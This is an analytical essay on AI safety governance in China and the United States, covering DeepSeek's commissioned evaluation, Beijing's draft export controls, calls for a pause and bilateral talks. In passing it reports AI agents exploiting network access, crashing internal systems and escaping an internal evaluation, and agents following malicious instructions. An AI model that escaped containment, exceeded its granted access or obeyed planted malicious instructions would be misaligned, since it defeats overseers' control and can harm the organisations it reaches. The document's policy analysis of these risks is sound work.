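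DeepSeek commissioned a safety evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 from Concordia AI, which designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. This is a good arrangement by the standards of the industry anywhere, but the evaluation came too late to affect the model's first release. It was published on 26 November, and Z.ai was already comparing its own model with DeepSeek's in August. The findings can still help users and improve the next model.

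Most of these steps are voluntary, and Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 *AI Safety Index* credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risk, but reviewers found that disclosures across the industry still fell short.

In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked for accounts of dangerous incidents in Chinese laboratories' technical papers. The papers describe agents that exploited network access they already had, and some that crashed internal systems. None reports an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment or attacked another organisation. Either this has not happened or the companies have not published it. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and American law is little stricter.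 Z.ai opened a public list of the flaws GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said it would publish through state databases.

### American objections to Chinese models

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, is less concerned about openness than about who builds the models. In June, Remler (2026) argued in *Red Lines* that the worst risks of Chinese AI come from China's political system. He writes that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and that Chinese models spread the Party's views and create dependence abroad even if nobody in Beijing acts. He also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

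Remler's most useful point is that governments should ask what a Chinese model can do, instead of focusing on how far it trails an American one. A model that can run a hacking campaign unaided is dangerous even if a better one exists. The London signatories' capability thresholds rest on the same idea. Remler also wants the American government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release.

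He is less convincing when he says that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense". His evidence includes items from the 2025 Framework such as "challenges to existing social order", but preventing loss of control is also a governing principle in that document. The DeepSeek figure is worrying evidence of poor defences, but it does not show that anyone in Beijing wanted them to be poor.

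In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap, worked well and cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison fits cost and dependence better than control, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't need the supplier's permission to keep using them. The Committee warns, however, that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. It also concedes that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. Banning Chinese models would leave those customers with closed ones and would not remove the copies criminals already have.

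### Beijing's draft export rules

The Chinese government has not settled the question either. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These reasons are close to the London signatories', though the ministry had industrial motives too, since the draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies.

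According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or replicating itself. Exporting the largest or highest-ranked models would require a licence. Colville lists two trillion parameters as one of several criteria, any of which would be enough to require one, while The Straits Times describes a rule that also depends on sensitive training data. Open-source exports would get an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

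The exemption is a problem for safety because nobody can take back a model once it is published. A developer with a model that is good at hacking might even have a reason to publish it before the ban takes effect. The effect of the rules depends largely on whether officials ever refuse an "automatic" licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that the ministry is using compulsory registration to collect data before it decides what to license. Registration applied at once, but the list was still a draft on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

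Concordia does not think the controls will end the release of open-weight models. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* also expects China to stay open for now, but under conditions that may not last. Xi encouraged open source in a July speech, but Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* warns against treating one line of that speech as a decision. Outsiders would learn more from the first refusal to license an open model on safety grounds than from another speech.

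### Who has asked for a pause

Some Chinese scholars have called for more than delaying a release. Huang and Zeng signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed the same institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

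The 2023 letter would have stopped work on the next generation of ordinary models, including Chinese ones. The 2025 statement concerns systems that do not exist yet, so a scientist can sign it and still help Chinese industry adopt AI as fast as possible. The statement is stricter in one respect, because it has no expiry date.

American proposals since July 2026 fall between them. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed legislation for frontier laboratories. The legislation would let the government block risky training and require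 a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before laboratories use a much stronger model to help build its successor.

### How China received the proposals

State media were hostile to Anthropic's proposal. In editorials on 13 and 14 September, Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily likened the three companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Both papers saw an attempt to preserve American dominance.

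The foreign ministry was milder and less consistent. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fearmongering" would only disrupt AI governance, but a day later he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He did not reject slowing down as such. The ministry also has an obvious diplomatic reason to object to rules that American executives propose among themselves.

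Chinese scholars hold a range of views on slowing down. Zeng said in February that it was better to slow down a little and make the foundations safe. Gao Wen thinks fear should not hold back development, and Huang would rather strengthen defenses than limit AI's capabilities. All three took these positions before September or in other contexts, so they were not judging Amodei's plan. Channel NewsAsia's account of the Chinese reaction quotes two newspapers, a spokesman and a minister, but no professors.

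The Chinese objection to slowing down is stronger than the editorials made it seem. A laboratory that agrees to stop while it is behind stays behind. American export controls have already left China's laboratories short of chips, and several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety it would let them have more computing power, since laboratories short of it cut corners on testing. The executives who want rivals to slow down also sell closed models that cost about twice as much to run as GLM-5.2, according to an estimate in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Westerners share some of this suspicion. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but does not accept it as cover for entrenching American laboratories.

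However, a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Amodei's waiting period addresses Zheng Nanning's warning about AI that takes charge of its own training, because it would give evaluators time to study a model before it shapes its successor. It would also disadvantage the leaders most, since followers could use the time to catch up.

Americans fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down. But the House Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, slowing frontier development in America would also slow Chinese developers, and both the American fear and the Chinese suspicion would be less justified.

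In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration, which they had to obey, finished its rules. That delayed releases in one country, whereas an international slowdown in training would need each government to check the other's data centres.

The argument depends mostly on whether developers use extra time well and whether anyone can verify compliance. Evaluators could check the first by testing the same model for deception and resistance to shutdown at the beginning and end of a waiting period. If 90 days bring no improvement, a short wait achieves little. To test verification, China and the United States could each declare a training run, conceal a small one and let the other's inspectors look for it. If the inspectors missed it, both the Chinese and the American objections to a mutual slowdown would be hard to answer.

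### Evaluators inside companies or state testing

Anthropic wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. In October it gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. China has proposed nothing similar. Channel NewsAsia describes a Chinese system of duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

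An evaluator inside the company can study models that the public has never seen. This is a considerable advantage, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, before any customer could have noticed a problem. But the company invites these evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them, whereas a state regulator doesn't need an invitation. Remler notes that Chinese rules require developers to pass a security assessment before launching a public product and to give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

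So far Beijing has used this power mainly to control information. People close to the regulators told Graylin that weapons misuse received comparatively little attention. The 2025 Framework did call for an AI safety assessment system, which the Carnegie Endowment considers one of the Framework's notable recommendations. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to run such a system. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, calls the lab China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused evaluation laboratory, and points out that engineers who train large models themselves understand how tests can go wrong.

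The same experience creates a conflict of interest, since the laboratory would be judging competitors. An American company could raise a similar objection to any state laboratory that also builds models. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that a bad result would affect a regulator's decision.

A fair comparison would give an embedded team and a state-appointed laboratory the same unreleased model and have both record their findings before launch. After a year of use, it would be clear which had foreseen more of the serious failures. No one has tried this yet. For now, the incidents of 2026 are evidence for access before release, and neither country yet has both that access and a regulator that uses it to look for loss of control.

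### Talks between the two governments

Xi and Trump agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, and Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic, according to Concordia. In July, people Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Their most frequent request was that Washington remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several also supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

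The Washington summit on 24 September produced less than that, mainly the channel for reporting AI incidents. Nothing reported from the meeting limits what either country may train or publish. Thorbecke doubts the channel will help much, since it can only deal with events after they happen. She recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call.

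Thorbecke would add direct contact between companies and researchers, and she has a good example. In September the Californian security company Calif showed that it could use AI tools to create an attack that took over a WeChat account in seconds. Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and she reports that Tencent's engineers quickly fixed the problem. This required no diplomats. But Tencent had good reason to accept the warning, and a developer whose own agent had escaped would have more to hide.

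Graylin cites as a precedent the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed even though they expected to remain adversaries. For AI, he suggests a common vocabulary for incidents, a form for reporting them and tests that both the United States and China recognise. He expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about bad actors in hacking, biology and chemistry than to proposals about loss of control. Triolo came back from the same conference more hopeful about loss of control, and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

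Open-weight models with strong hacking skills may be the most promising subject for the next round because, according to Lawfare, neither government is likely to want everyone to have them. The first serious incident will test the channel. If a Chinese agent breaks into an American hospital, or an American agent breaks into a Chinese bank, the responsible government may report it within hours, or the other side may learn of it from the victim.
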